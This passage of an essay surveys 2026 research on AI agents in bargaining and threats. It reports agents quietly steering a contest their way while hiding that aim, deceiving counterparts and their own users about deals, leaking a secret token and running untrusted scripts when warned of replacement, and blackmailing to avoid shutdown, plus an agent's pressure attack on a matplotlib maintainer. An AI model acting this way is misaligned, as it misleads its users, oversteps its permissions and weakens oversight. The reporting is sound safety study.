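The experiment is more like the aftermath of a commitment race, because the agents' instructions had committed them to incompatible goals. They could make peace because they were willing to set those instructions aside, an option that agents with irrevocable commitments would not have had.

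In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself not to be seen looking for a measure that suited it. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

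Such a contest avoids further damage, like the lottery that replaces a war between Aliceland and Bobbesia, but each side has a reason to propose the version it expects to win. The losing agents' users had no say in whether to hold the contest.

It may also have helped that all three agents were copies of one model. Anthropic found that copies tend to act alike, which can be good or bad for them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all chose the same strategy, defected at the same time and lost much of their reward. In a pricing game, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers with no direct way to communicate used a public list to match each other's prices to the cent. None of these experiments tested how Mythos 5 would treat an agent from another developer.

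### How readily models concede

Some early models were generous bargainers. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, both models from 2024. In the medium version of the game, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gains, compared with 59% for people. But people mostly proposed even exchanges, while the models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The researchers warn that tougher opponents could exploit this habit, though they never mixed people and models in one group.

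Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models against a simulated trader. The trader had a hidden price limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a stance that could be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas determined its moves, and a language model only put them into words. Each model bargained 1,800 times. The table compares four of them with a simple rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer:

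| | Deals closed when a deal was possible | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99% | 69% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99% | 61% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 99% | 53% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 52% | 19% |
| **Simple rule** | 99.9% | 39% |

Almost all the models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much they gave away to do so.

The thirteen models were good at keeping to a firm limit. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. Twelve of the models never made a deal in these cases, and the other did so about once in 600 attempts. But breaking off the talks left a model no worse off than before, and a model that keeps to its limit in those conditions might not do so under threat.

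Most models earned the least from the version of the trader that bargained hard and used pressuring language. This trader also made tougher offers, so its language may not have been the cause. A better test of language compares traders whose messages revealed their stance with similar traders whose messages did not. All 13 models did worse when the messages revealed the trader's stance, by 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain, even though the messages never changed what the trader did. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages drew out extra concessions and that pressure made the models' behaviour less reliable. If so, an opponent could gain something from a model just by changing the tone of its messages.

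Each model also had a recognizable bargaining style that changed little from one kind of trader to another. Someone who knew which model an agent used could therefore partly predict how it would concede, even without a copy of the model's weights.

Knowing the opponent helped some models much more than others. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 its opponent's limit, urgency and stance, it did at least as well as the best policy they could calculate. Giving it only accurate probabilities for these facts closed just 1% of the gap. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from knowing the facts for certain, which suggests that information about an opponent helps only an agent that can use it to make better offers.

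### Bluffing and believing

In a different set-up, knowing more made models do worse. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a price limit, and the researchers varied who knew the other's. Game theory predicts that an agent gains from knowing the other side's limit, but the opposite happened with every model. These are the average shares of the available gain:

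| | Seller doesn't know buyer's limit | Seller knows it | Buyer doesn't know seller's limit | Buyer knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

In each case, the other side knew only a range of possible limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side conceded towards them. The result resembles Slepnev's game, in which the better predictor gets $1, but nothing suggests that the uninformed models planned this.

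It also seems to conflict with the simulated-trader test, where Opus 4.7 exploited the trader well once it knew the trader's hidden facts. But in that test Opus 4.7 reasoned at length before each move and faced an opponent that followed fixed formulas, while here it had extended reasoning switched off and faced a copy of itself. The difference in reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering and still did worse when it knew more.

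The informed agents also tried to mislead. Another model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful against their own interest). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but the misleading claims still didn't earn the informed agents a better price.

This changed when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its profit as the only reward. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by 45% of the available gain, and training it as a seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. It became less honest in both roles. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price so high that the untrained buyer lost money. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals than before and wasted some of the gains. A developer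 who trains an agent only on its profits might therefore make it more deceptive by accident.

Models also bluff about how firmly their position is fixed. Schelling's house buyer needed a bet to make that kind of claim believable. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. The agent either had its user's wishes in its instructions or could consult the user, played by another model, during the talks. Having a user to consult raised payouts by 13.7% on average.

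The presence of a user also changed how honestly the agents bargained. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations when a user was present, compared with 2.92% without one. In one case, the user had described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Agents also invented reasons to hurry, such as saying they would go to other buyers when there were none. This was rare, but it rose from 0.2% without a user to 0.9% with one.

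Neither kind of bluff noticeably increased the agents' payouts. Schelling would have expected this. However, the two agents in each negotiation were copies of one model, and they might have reacted differently to a different model. The higher payouts came from what the user told the agent. When the user replied only "I'll leave it to you", payouts did not rise, but the agents still misbehaved more than they did without a user.

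In about 13% of negotiations, the agent gave its own user a false or incomplete account of the talks. One agent urged its user to accept a deal by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to lower the price. Pan and colleagues found that half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents misled or pressured their user in some way, compared with 1.6% of those using GPT-5.6 Terra. This matters when a person decides whether to give in to a threat but hears about it only from their agent.

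How a target should respond to a threat depends partly on whether it can tell a bluff from a real commitment. It will give in to bluffs if it believes threats too easily, and refuse someone who is committed to carrying out the threat if it is too sceptical.

Anthropic's multi-agent experiments tested both kinds of mistake. In the first test, a Claude model made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the model. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the source lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

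In the second test, groups of four agents had to trust a colleague who had important information that the others lacked. Mythos 5 groups made the right choice about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Making the models more sceptical in general would help with the first problem but worsen the second, as Anthropic points out, and the same would be true of threats.

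### A warning of replacement

Researchers at AE Studio tested whether agents would break a security rule to get help with a task. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, they modelled the test on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents built unauthorized forums, stole credentials and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but joining it meant handing over the token and running an untrusted setup script. Across 181 trials, agents gave up the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%.

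The researchers also warned some agents that this was their last attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed. Of the agents that received this warning, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others.

The forum was making an offer, since refusing would have left the agents as they were. The warning came from the researchers, who wanted a repaired service and had nothing to gain from the script. It made failure worse for the agents, much as a worse disagreement point lowers what a bargainer gets in Nash's theory. This suggests that a threatener might be able to get an agent to break its rules by making failure worse, but nobody in the experiment made a threat in order to profit from the agent's response.

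The model made a large difference. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in its 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked information. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only eight told their users unprompted, though all 43 admitted it when asked. (Since 43 is more than 15% of 181 trials, the count may include other trials.) An agent that gave in to extortion might likewise not report it until asked.

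### Threats that models make of their own accord

In tests published in 2025, models from several developers blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original tests, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). This follow-up covers 14 newer models and describes agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. None of its four main case studies involves blackmail.

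These results are weak evidence of how often models would make threats in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they were testing, and some models wrote that they might be in a test.

They also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a change that an AI agent had proposed. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Like a threat, the attack could get the agent what it wanted only by changing somebody's mind. But the agent carried it out without first saying what it would do if he refused.

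All of these targets were people. The surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues measured how often models gave in to threats, but the threats were fixed texts, some spoken by human characters, and no AI on the other side could respond or follow through. In the bargaining studies, the closest thing to a threat between AIs came from an agent that bluffed about going to other buyers, who didn't exist. If it had walked away, the other side would have lost only the deal. None of these studies reports how often one AI gives in when another threatens to harm it.
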